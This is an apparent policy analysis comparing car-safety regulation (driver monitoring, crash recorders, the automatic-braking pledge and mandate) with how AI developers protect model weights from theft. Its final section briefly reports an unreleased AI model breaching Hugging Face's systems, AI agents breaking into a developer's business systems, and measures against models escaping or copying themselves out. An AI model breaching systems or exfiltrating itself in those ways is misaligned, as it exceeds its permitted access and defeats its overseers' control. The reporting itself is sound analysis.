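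The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which crash-tests and rates cars for buyers, uses a stricter rule in its ratings. The NTSB compared the two rules.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
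| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Ford because it applies the October 2025 version of the criteria to a 2022 model. Still, the first three differences depend largely on how the software counts.

It is unclear whether the stricter rule would have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so he would have exceeded the limit of 10. But he had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and after the second he went back to the screen. A third might have had as little effect. Anyone relying on the stricter rule has to assume that it would have changed his habits earlier in the drive, or that the car would have slowed down after repeated warnings.

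Eight days later, on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. The monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

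NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and told him to look at a phone. Each time, the system classified him as looking at the windshield. The camera sat on the steering column facing his head, so it could not capture what was between his eyes and the road. This fault is harder to fix than the timer and may require a camera in a different place. Better gaze monitoring would also not have addressed the Philadelphia driver's impairment, though a system that detected it might have stopped her from driving at all. Congress has ordered NHTSA to require such technology, but NHTSA has missed the deadline for the rule.

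The NTSB asked Ford to count short glances over a longer period, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and to time its warnings so that drivers spend less time looking away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with partial automation. It also objected that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, and that they could cruise at up to 113 miles per hour with their hands on the wheel.

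### Crashes that leave no record

Investigators could reconstruct the San Antonio driver's glances only because Ford had chosen to record them. US law requires crash recorders to store data such as speed and braking, but not whether partial automation was on or what warnings it gave the driver. The module that should have stored most of the BlueCruise data in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived. Investigators could read the surviving data only with Ford's help and a tool that is not for sale.

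Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, when an employee saw the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, about a month after it happened. The data its cars sent back did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total. No other carmaker had reported more than 99. Tesla's systems probably cover far more miles than most, but the NTSB thinks the gap is too large to be explained by differences between the systems alone. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its cases from data its cars transmitted, whereas most of its rivals wait for customers to complain or file a claim.

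A carmaker therefore benefits from not collecting crash data. If it equips its cars to report crashes, its total rises and its cars look less safe than those of a rival that collects nothing. As in the used-car market, buyers can't tell which product is better, but here publishing the information hurts the company that invested in it. Without the data, managers also find it harder to justify every other safeguard, because they can't count the crashes that better monitoring would have prevented.

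In 2017 the NTSB asked for standard crash data on automated driving, and in 2020 it classed the government's response as unacceptable. NHTSA planned to start work on a rule in late 2024, then dropped the plan in 2025. In 2026 the NTSB tried again, asking for recorders that store the automation's status, warnings and faults, and for systems that alert the manufacturer to a reportable crash. The European Union has required broader recording in new passenger car models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. Those recorders must store the state of the car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

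### Europe's rule

The European Union also requires a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The rule has applied to new models since July 2024 and to every new car since July 2026. It covers ordinary driving as well as partial automation, so a carmaker cannot avoid it by leaving out the automation. The underlying law dates from November 2019, so carmakers had more than four and a half years to prepare new models and more than six and a half to prepare the rest of their range.

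Euro NCAP's ratings give carmakers a reason to do more than the law demands. To get the top rating, a carmaker's cars must track the driver's eyes and meet the stricter tests in the table. American buyers can consult the IIHS, but the US government's own car ratings don't yet cover driver monitoring. In 2022, NHTSA put it on a ten-year plan for those ratings, and the NTSB replied that such systems "are far from novel technologies".

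There is no good evidence yet on how many crashes Europe's rule prevents, because it has covered all new cars for only a few months. The rule does show that regulators can write a requirement carmakers can meet, which weakens the argument that a US standard would be premature. It may also make a US standard cheaper to meet, since companies that sell on both continents have already designed the equipment.

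Europe has not settled what to do about more capable automation. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving for use under the driver's supervision, after 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometres of driving on European roads. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. According to Popa, five more countries then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. The Dutch assessment is confidential, as Tesla requested in 2024, so outsiders can't see how well the driver monitoring performed.

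### Money or annoyance

Some carmakers fitted driver-monitoring cameras in the United States years before anyone required them. General Motors put one in a Cadillac in 2017, and Ford followed with BlueCruise. Both were selling hands-free driving, and a steering torque sensor cannot continuously monitor a driver whose hands are off the wheel. The camera let them offer a feature that customers would pay for, and Ford charges a subscription for its hands-free mode once the free period ends. Safety was therefore not their only reason for fitting cameras. A company whose system required hands on the wheel could make do with the torque sensor it already had.

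Cost could plausibly explain why Tesla left a driver-facing camera out of the Model S and Model X until 2021. It explains much less about the Model 3, which had a camera above the mirror for almost four years before Tesla used it to check on drivers. It also doesn't explain why a glance of a fifth of a second resets a timer, or why a recall remedy leaves one of its five changes switched off. Changing a number in software costs little once engineers have tested it. Tesla's warnings also came sooner in Europe than in the United States, and only the software differed.

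These choices make more sense as attempts to avoid annoying people. People buy partial automation mostly to make driving less work, and a strict monitor restores some of that work. Tesla seems to have gone further and treated drowsiness as a reason to use the product. The congressman objected in his letter to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving) when the car detects that they are drowsy.

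Carmakers can fairly reply that an irritating safeguard may protect nobody. Drivers in 1974 disconnected the seat-belt interlock, and a driver today can buy a steering-wheel weight or stop noticing a chime that sounds every three minutes. A camera that mistakes sunglasses for sleep would teach people to ignore its warnings. The BlueCruise crashes also lend a little support to Musk's claim that eye tracking was ineffective, although Tesla has since adopted a camera itself and NHTSA found that the torque check was failing badly. But a carmaker can reduce false alarms without giving up true ones. Euro NCAP requires a driver to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count, which is a small demand on someone who is supposed to be watching the road all the time.

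Competition makes carmakers more reluctant to add warnings that annoy drivers. A car that warns drivers after three seconds is more annoying to drive than a rival's car that waits for five, and buyers will notice the chimes on a test drive long before they learn what the warnings prevent. A US standard would remove the rival's advantage even if it didn't make the equipment any cheaper.

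## Automatic braking under a voluntary pledge and under a mandate

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the best counterexample to the claim that companies add safeguards only when the law requires them. Nearly every new car sold in the United States has it, yet no carmaker has to install it before September 2029.

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system uses radar, cameras or other sensors to detect a vehicle or pedestrian in the car's path. It warns the driver before it brakes, and it adds force if the driver brakes too gently. *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (Lowy, 2016) reported that 17 of the 194 most popular models then had AEB as standard, and 71 more offered it in an options package.

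In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on virtually all their new vehicles. NHTSA and the IIHS, the insurers' research institute, had negotiated the pledge. According to IIHS (2016), the deadline was September 2022 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and September 2025 for those rated at up to 10,000, a class that includes large pickups and vans. "Virtually all" meant at least 95 percent of each company's vehicles in the 12 months after the deadline.

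All 20 carmakers kept their promise, and by late 2023 each had AEB on at least 95 percent of its lighter vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis, the last of them, has now met the target with heavier vehicles included. Only five of the 20 sell vehicles in the heavier class in the United States. That class had no separate target, so a company could have left many of its big pickups without AEB and still averaged 95 percent overall, but Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan equipped all their heavier vehicles.

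The IIHS estimates that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by 50 percent, and that versions able to detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent.

### What the pledge left out

The pledge set a low standard for performance. In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a much higher one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127.

| | 2016 pledge | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95 percent of each company's | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
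| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests by day and in the dark |
| Top speed at which the system must work | 25 mph | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Braking for no reason | No test | Two tests |

A car could meet the pledge by slowing from 12 mph to 2 in the slower test, even if it hit the target at the full 25 mph in the faster one. At 62 mph it would have about six times as much energy as at 25. (The 62 mph tests are slightly easier than they sound. In the 2023 proposal, which the final rule mostly follows, the driver also brakes in those tests, and the top speed without any braking by the driver is 50 mph.)

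Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, predicted in 2016 that the pledge would save few lives, if any, because it committed companies to so little. NHTSA came close to agreeing when it adopted the standard, noting that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph. The pledge also left out pedestrians, which mattered even more. In 2019, crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians, more than three times the 1,798 people who died in rear-end crashes. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

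Many carmakers have gone well beyond the pledge. But the pledge is evidence only that companies will voluntarily install a basic version of a safeguard, not that they would all install one that stops for a pedestrian at night.

### Twenty-three dollars or four thousand

NHTSA estimates that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives, prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries, and cost $354 million in 2020 prices. Americans buy roughly 15.5 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the average cost is about $23 per vehicle. The figure is low because nearly all of those vehicles would have AEB anyway. NHTSA assumed that every vehicle would need better software, at about $18 each, and that one in 20 would also need a second radar, at about $93.

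The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, surveyed its members and estimated the cost at $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA (2024) replied that the higher figure included head-up displays and lidar, a laser sensor, neither of which the standard requires. NHTSA's assumption that only one vehicle in 20 needs new hardware is also open to doubt. The Alliance argued that information from Bosch, a large supplier, suggested bigger changes would be needed, and Volkswagen said detecting pedestrians in the dark might require infrared cameras.

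The dispute matters less than the gap between the figures suggests. NHTSA values the benefits from each year's new vehicles at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, or roughly $400 to $490 per vehicle. If half of all vehicles needed the extra radar, the average cost would rise to only about $65. The standard would still be worthwhile at $200, the bottom of the industry's range, but at $4,200 its cost would far exceed its benefits. In the airbag dispute, the industry's estimates tended to be too high and the government's too low, and a true cost between $23 and $200 would fit that pattern.

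### Braking for nothing

The carmakers also object that a car with a more sensitive system will sometimes brake when nothing is there, and may then be hit from behind. To avoid a collision at a higher speed, a car has to start braking earlier, when a collision is less certain. Toyota pointed out that software can't predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step back out of the way after the car has begun to brake.

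Existing systems do sometimes brake on a false alarm. Carmakers have recalled vehicles for it, and NHTSA has opened several investigations. But neither the Alliance nor NHTSA knows how much more often it would happen under the standard. The Alliance offered a simulation of what could follow a false alarm, but no evidence that false alarms would become more common. NHTSA assumed in its calculations that the rate of false alarms would not change, and admitted that it lacked the data to estimate a rate.

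The conclusion doesn't depend much on NHTSA's convenient assumption. Extra false alarms from each year's new vehicles would have to do nearly $6 billion of harm to cancel out the standard's net benefit. The agency can also order a recall if a particular model brakes without cause too often.

The Alliance was right about one of the tests, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The car normally has about 0.35 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking. The Alliance calculated that if the permitted positioning errors all reduced that time, a narrow car would have only 0.15 seconds, too little for any system. NHTSA checked the calculation and changed the test.

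### From 2027 to 2031

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's proposal of June 2023 would have given carmakers three years from the final rule to meet most of the standard, which meant 2027, and a fourth year for some of the tests in the dark. The final rule gave carmakers until 1 September 2029 because NHTSA decided the technology needed more time to mature.

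The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to reconsider. Among other things, they wanted it to let cars touch the target at up to 6 mph and to pass any car that succeeded in, say, five of seven runs. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified some details but kept the date and the ban on contact.

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2025). The group has called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (quoted in Shepardson, *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*). Three days after the filing, the new administration froze recent regulations. The court then put the case on hold at the government's request, but the 2029 deadline stayed in force throughout (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

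On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment. If NHTSA adopts the change, carmakers will have had more than seven years to comply, compared with nearly six for airbags.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

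Two years earlier, NHTSA had used test results to argue that 2029 was achievable. The best car in its 2023 tests hit the target in only three runs, each time at about 3 mph or less. Those were among the five runs in which the car ahead braked. The car cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. NHTSA also pointed out that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to develop new technology, so it could set this one even if no existing car passed every test.

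The two sets of results are consistent, because one good car can show that a standard is feasible even if most cars fail it. The 2025 models' failures are weak evidence about what carmakers could build by 2029, since the deadline was still four years away and carmakers had designed most of those models before the rule was final. Newer models would be better evidence, although a carmaker that has expected an extension since early 2025 has had less reason to hurry.

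Safety groups objected the same day. The National Consumers League (2026) condemned the delay to what it called lifesaving technology. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that an industry that already puts some form of AEB in 90 percent of new cars should be able to comply by 2029. That is not a strong argument, because a system that meets the pledge may fall far short of the standard. The group makes a better point when it says the government is inconsistent to speed up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time to meet the braking standard.

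NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 362 lives over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles, so a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths. The number will be smaller if many cars meet the standard early, as NHTSA expected in 2024. But cars sold without the better system during the delay will never have to get it, because the standard applies only to new vehicles.

Allowing contact at low speed, as the carmakers requested, would seem to do little harm by comparison. NHTSA calculated that it would lead to about one more pedestrian death and three more serious injuries a year, and reduce the standard's benefits to pedestrians by about 5 percent. The agency refused because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. Yet the best car from 2023 that it tested would have passed every test with that allowance. Looser limits on contact might have made the 2029 deadline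 easier to keep, though they would not help a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

### Tests that got harder

Between the pledge and the standard, carmakers improved AEB partly to earn better ratings. The IIHS began rating pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added tests at night. The pledge was based on the IIHS's original test, run at 12 and 25 mph. In 2024 the IIHS replaced that test with a faster one that also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. In IIHS tests at about 43 mph, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle on every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models.

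The tests don't account for all of that rise, because NHTSA had proposed its standard in June 2023 and carmakers knew a rule was coming. Still, no rule was in force, and the improvement came much faster than a mandate with five years' lead time would have required.

Other organisations offer similar rewards. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* explains that a car can be one of the organisation's annual Top Picks only if its AEB works at highway speeds. Consumer Reports supports the federal standard anyway, because AEB performance still varies widely between models.

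The government added automatic emergency braking to its own safety ratings starting with the 2018 model year. By 2022, about 65 percent of new vehicles could pass the test. NHTSA had found that electronic stability control and rear-view cameras likewise reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while they were part of the ratings. Ratings seem to persuade most carmakers, but a substantial minority hold out. NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian detection as fast, because it protects someone other than the buyer.

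A rating also has to become stricter as cars improve, or it stops giving carmakers a reason to do better. In 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian detection and a tougher AEB test to its ratings from the 2026 model year. In September 2025 it postponed the change by a year at the Alliance's request, as Shepardson reported in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*. The Alliance complained, fairly, that NHTSA had not published the procedures for its pedestrian crash tests. It also objected that very few vehicles would qualify for the top rating. That is a weaker reason for delay, because a carmaker gains most from a top rating when few rivals have one.

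For 2026 models, NHTSA (2025) agreed to give credit for the new driver-assistance features if the manufacturer attested that its cars passed the tests. Buyers therefore got some information a year early, but it came from the manufacturers.

### How voluntary was the pledge?

Carmakers made the pledge knowing that regulation was possible. Two months earlier, in January 2016, two consumer groups and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had formally asked the agency to require AEB. NHTSA had just announced that it would start rating the systems. On the day of the pledge, the agency said it would continue working on regulation.

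Claybrook thought the companies wanted a long lead time to save money, because they could then add AEB when they were redesigning a model anyway. NHTSA defended the pledge as faster than a rule, which it thought could not take effect before 2025. The IIHS estimated that having AEB three years sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

The law required NHTSA to answer the request for a mandate within 120 days. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*, the agency missed the deadline and the petitioners sued. In January 2017 NHTSA denied the request in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), on the ground that the carmakers had already agreed to install the technology. Their promise therefore helped them delay a mandate. NHTSA had thought one possible by 2025, but it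 will now arrive in 2029 or 2031.

The pledge may not have led to more deaths overall than a mandate would have. The technology was less mature in 2016, so a rule written then would probably have required little more than the pledge did, and it would have taken effect later. But NHTSA could have tightened that rule as the systems improved, instead of starting from nothing in 2021.

Carmakers' later behavior suggests that they didn't need an immediate threat of regulation. NHTSA refused to require AEB in January 2017, and Congress didn't order a requirement until November 2021. Yet about 90 percent of the light vehicles they made in 2022 had AEB, and they must have designed most of those before Congress acted. They still faced a more distant threat, because a company that broke its pledge would have undermined NHTSA's reason for not regulating.

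The pledge also dealt with the problem of competition. Each carmaker knew that 19 rivals had promised to bear the same cost, and all 20 had to publish their progress every year. The companies in the earlier two-company game had no such assurance.

AEB was an easy safeguard to agree on, too. It protects the buyer's own car and passengers, and insurers gain from it. Unlike driver monitoring, it hardly ever bothers anyone. Volkswagen gave NHTSA data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers may switch AEB off, and only 0.2 percent of the cars had it switched off more than ten times in a total of 12 million trips. (Volkswagen was arguing for an off switch in American cars, which the standard forbids.)

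The prospect of regulation probably did more to get the carmakers to make the pledge than to make them keep it. They chose a level of performance that some cars on sale had already reached. When NHTSA required a level that no car in its 2023 tests had met on every run, the trade group representing many of the same companies challenged the requirement in court.

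## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer cannot recall stolen model weights the way Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023, by sending out new software. The weights are a file of numbers that the thief can copy as often as he likes and use without ever connecting to the developer's computers again. The developer still has its own copy, so its service runs as before, and it may not learn of the theft for years.

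Many of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model's weights. Anthropic's classifiers run alongside Claude on servers that Anthropic controls, so someone who stole Claude's weights would not get the classifiers. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief could retrain it to comply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) justifies guarding the weights of dangerous models on the grounds that anyone who has them may be able to remove the safeguards.

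A thief also avoids nearly all the cost of building a model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND counted one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both were much weaker than today's models, so those leaks are a poor guide to what a theft would do now.

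If someone used stolen weights to attack hospitals or make a weapon, most of the victims would be bystanders, and few could show in court which model the attacker used, let alone where he got it.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

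| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who aim at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive interaction, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access for few people, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
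| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, special hardware for all outside connections, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal because SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

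A company can't make up for a gap in one part of its security by spending more on another. If it guards its main servers well but leaves an extra copy of the weights on a weaker system, a thief can steal that copy. Automatic braking, by contrast, is useful even when it has gaps, since a car that brakes well by day but badly at night still prevents daytime crashes.

The higher security levels are much vaguer than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Above that, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND says its lists of measures are guidance and not a complete standard, so a claim to have reached SL4 is partly an opinion about attacks the company may never have faced.

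RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It added that parts of the work might take years.

### What the developers promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks, and all but Naver's covered model weight security, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three leading developers use different capability thresholds and measure security differently.

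| Developer | Capability threshold | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Enough help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation to cause severe harm | SL2, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
| Google | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | SL3 |
| Google | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
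| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic training in making known chemical or biological weapons | At least its present protections, which it calls ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | AI can stand in for the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | For itself, at least ASL-3 over more uses; for the industry, about SL4 |
| Anthropic | AI can replace its research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | For itself, research into extreme security and close internal monitoring; for the industry, about SL4 |
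| OpenAI | "High" capability | Security controls during development |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Stronger safeguards during development, even with no plan to release |

Google explains its choices more fully than the others. It thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are mostly too poorly equipped to steal the weights, so SL2 with additions is enough. But a more capable thief could sell or publish the weights, which would give those people access too. For cyberattacks, Google argues that defenders will also have AI and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. It accepts large sacrifices for security only when a model can fully automate AI research, because whoever stole such a model could use it to build far more dangerous ones.

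Google has adopted RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so two companies that both report SL3 may have taken quite different measures. Google may also settle for less than the recommended level if its rivals don't protect similar models any better.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is widest for security. Anthropic thinks that if a model could replace its researchers, the industry would need roughly SL4, with protection against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. Its own plan for that point commits it to several projects but not to any security level. Its promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, had also covered protection against theft.

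OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, pointed out that OpenAI had set a Critical threshold but had not yet specified what it would do when a model crossed it. OpenAI had to decide this quickly in August 2026.

### What they seem to have

Outside estimates made in 2026 place the leading companies near SL3, though the people who made them cannot inspect the systems. The companies' own statements are broadly consistent with these estimates. Anthropic says it hopes and expects that its weights are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but this is also a judgment, and the company has an interest in the answer. Anthropic is still experimenting with the isolation that RAND's top levels require, so it is presumably well short of SL5.

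Anthropic removes some details from its public security plans to avoid helping attackers. This precaution is sensible, but customers will find it harder to tell which of two developers has better security, much as Akerlof's used-car buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one.

Three incidents in 2026 offer a little more evidence. In the first, people without permission gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the model was the first to complete every task in a widely used test of hacking skill. Unauthorised use of such a model is serious, but it differs from theft of the weights because the weights stay on servers the users don't control, and the developer can cut off their access.

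In October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

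On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

There is no evidence that anyone took a model in these cases, but they don't show that the weights were safe either. Companies usually guard their weights more closely than their payroll, so a break-in at one is weak evidence about the security of the other. Still, the three cases involved a contractor, a supplier and an employee, the routes that SL3 is supposed to close and SL2 largely leaves open. The sample also omits the most worrying thefts. Government experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states.

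### What stronger security costs

Researchers work faster when many of them have free access to a model, and higher levels of security restrict much of that access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let researchers run and study a model through software without giving them the file that contains the weights.

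The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while the text it generates takes up very little space. In an invented example, a group of machines generates a billion words a day, or about 6 gigabytes. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would not affect normal service, but a thief would need 200 days to take out a 2-terabyte file. Some experts thought such caps extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. Scale may explain part of the disagreement. A service that generated a trillion words a day would send out 6 terabytes, and a single cap high enough to allow that would let a thief take the whole file in about eight hours. The company would have to cap each small group of machines separately.

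From SL4 upwards, a company cannot rely on ordinary computers and software at the critical points. It needs special hardware for every outside connection and may have to change the layout of its data centres. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the next step should be confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted even while working on it. This technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where the company needs them to serve customers. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to repair an urgent fault.

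Tightening security in a hurry disrupted OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began to suspect that another, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". More of the work went into keeping models from escaping than into keeping thieves out, but the two overlap, because a training system with fewer routes to the internet also gives a thief fewer ways to remove the weights. Google says its security measures also guard against a model that copies itself out.

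OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work before long. If they do, protection will get cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did, which gives a company some reason to wait. But the same models will make attackers better, so a company that waits for lower prices will also need more protection.

### Work that takes longer than the warning

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. Suppose that capability calls for an isolated facility, which takes a hypothetical three years to design, build and staff. To have it ready in time, the company should have started in early 2024, before RAND had published its security levels.

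| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy ties stricter security to capability thresholds |
| 2024 | RAND says SL5 is not yet possible and that parts of it may take years |
| February 2026 | Anthropic plans small-scale experiments in extreme security |
| May 2026 | Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and tightens the protection of its weights |
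| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra as its first Critical model |
| October 2026 | Anthropic reports a working prototype and begins to put some of the controls into use |
| Early 2027 | Earliest date at which Anthropic finds automated research plausible |
| 1 July 2027 | Anthropic's target for a broad hardening of its internal systems |

On this schedule, Anthropic could have a model that needs roughly SL4 security across the industry several months before it finishes a general hardening of its own systems. Even then, it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list, and it doesn't say that those improvements would meet SL4.

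Anthropic has been more open about this than its competitors, and not all of the delay looks like putting safety off. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its old targets, records that the company moved the first phase of its isolation project from May to September 2026. It put the staff on general hardening instead, which it thought would improve safety more in the short run. That may well have been right, since the company's weakest point is probably an ordinary one. Anthropic more or less met the new date. It built trial environments to measure how much isolation slows the work and looked into the systems that would take longest to change, but it put little effort into the matching physical security, which it has since made a separate goal. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that it has become less pessimistic since May.

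OpenAI's handling of Astra, which began in August and took 27 days, is the best evidence against the need for a long head start. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before. It announced encryption and other new protections for the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced the release two days later in *Safety overview* (2026).

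So a company with money and a security team can do a lot in a month, particularly if it is willing to stop work in the meantime. But OpenAI mostly changed software and procedures in data centres it was already running, and it had the safety capacity to do so. Nobody can design a new chip, build a guarded facility or vet several hundred employees in 27 days, and OpenAI has not said that it reached SL4. It also concluded that its policy no longer fitted its models. On 18 August it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

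Developers can't easily claim that they had no warning. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI companies support, pointed to researchers' forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a demanding software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within roughly a year. Leading models went on to score about 80 percent, and Mythos later scored 93. Meserole concluded that the hacking ability of the 2026 models should not have surprised anyone. A forecast that is off by six months is good enough for planning a three-year project, even though a test score is only a rough guide to when a model will cross a threshold.

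### Would developers do this anyway?

Developers have strong private reasons to guard their weights. The weights may represent hundreds of millions of dollars of work, which a rival could get for nothing by copying them. This probably explains why developers have protected them as much as they have without a mandate. Whether this incentive is enough depends on who the thief is. A foreign intelligence service that takes a copy for its own use may never compete for customers, so the theft may not hurt the developer's sales.

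Suppose, again with invented figures, that stronger security costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The security is then worth $600 million a year to society but only $60 million to the developer. A developer acting out of self-interest would pay for it only if a theft would cost the company more than $3.3 billion. Some developers may stand to lose that much if a commercial rival stole their weights, but few would if a spy did.

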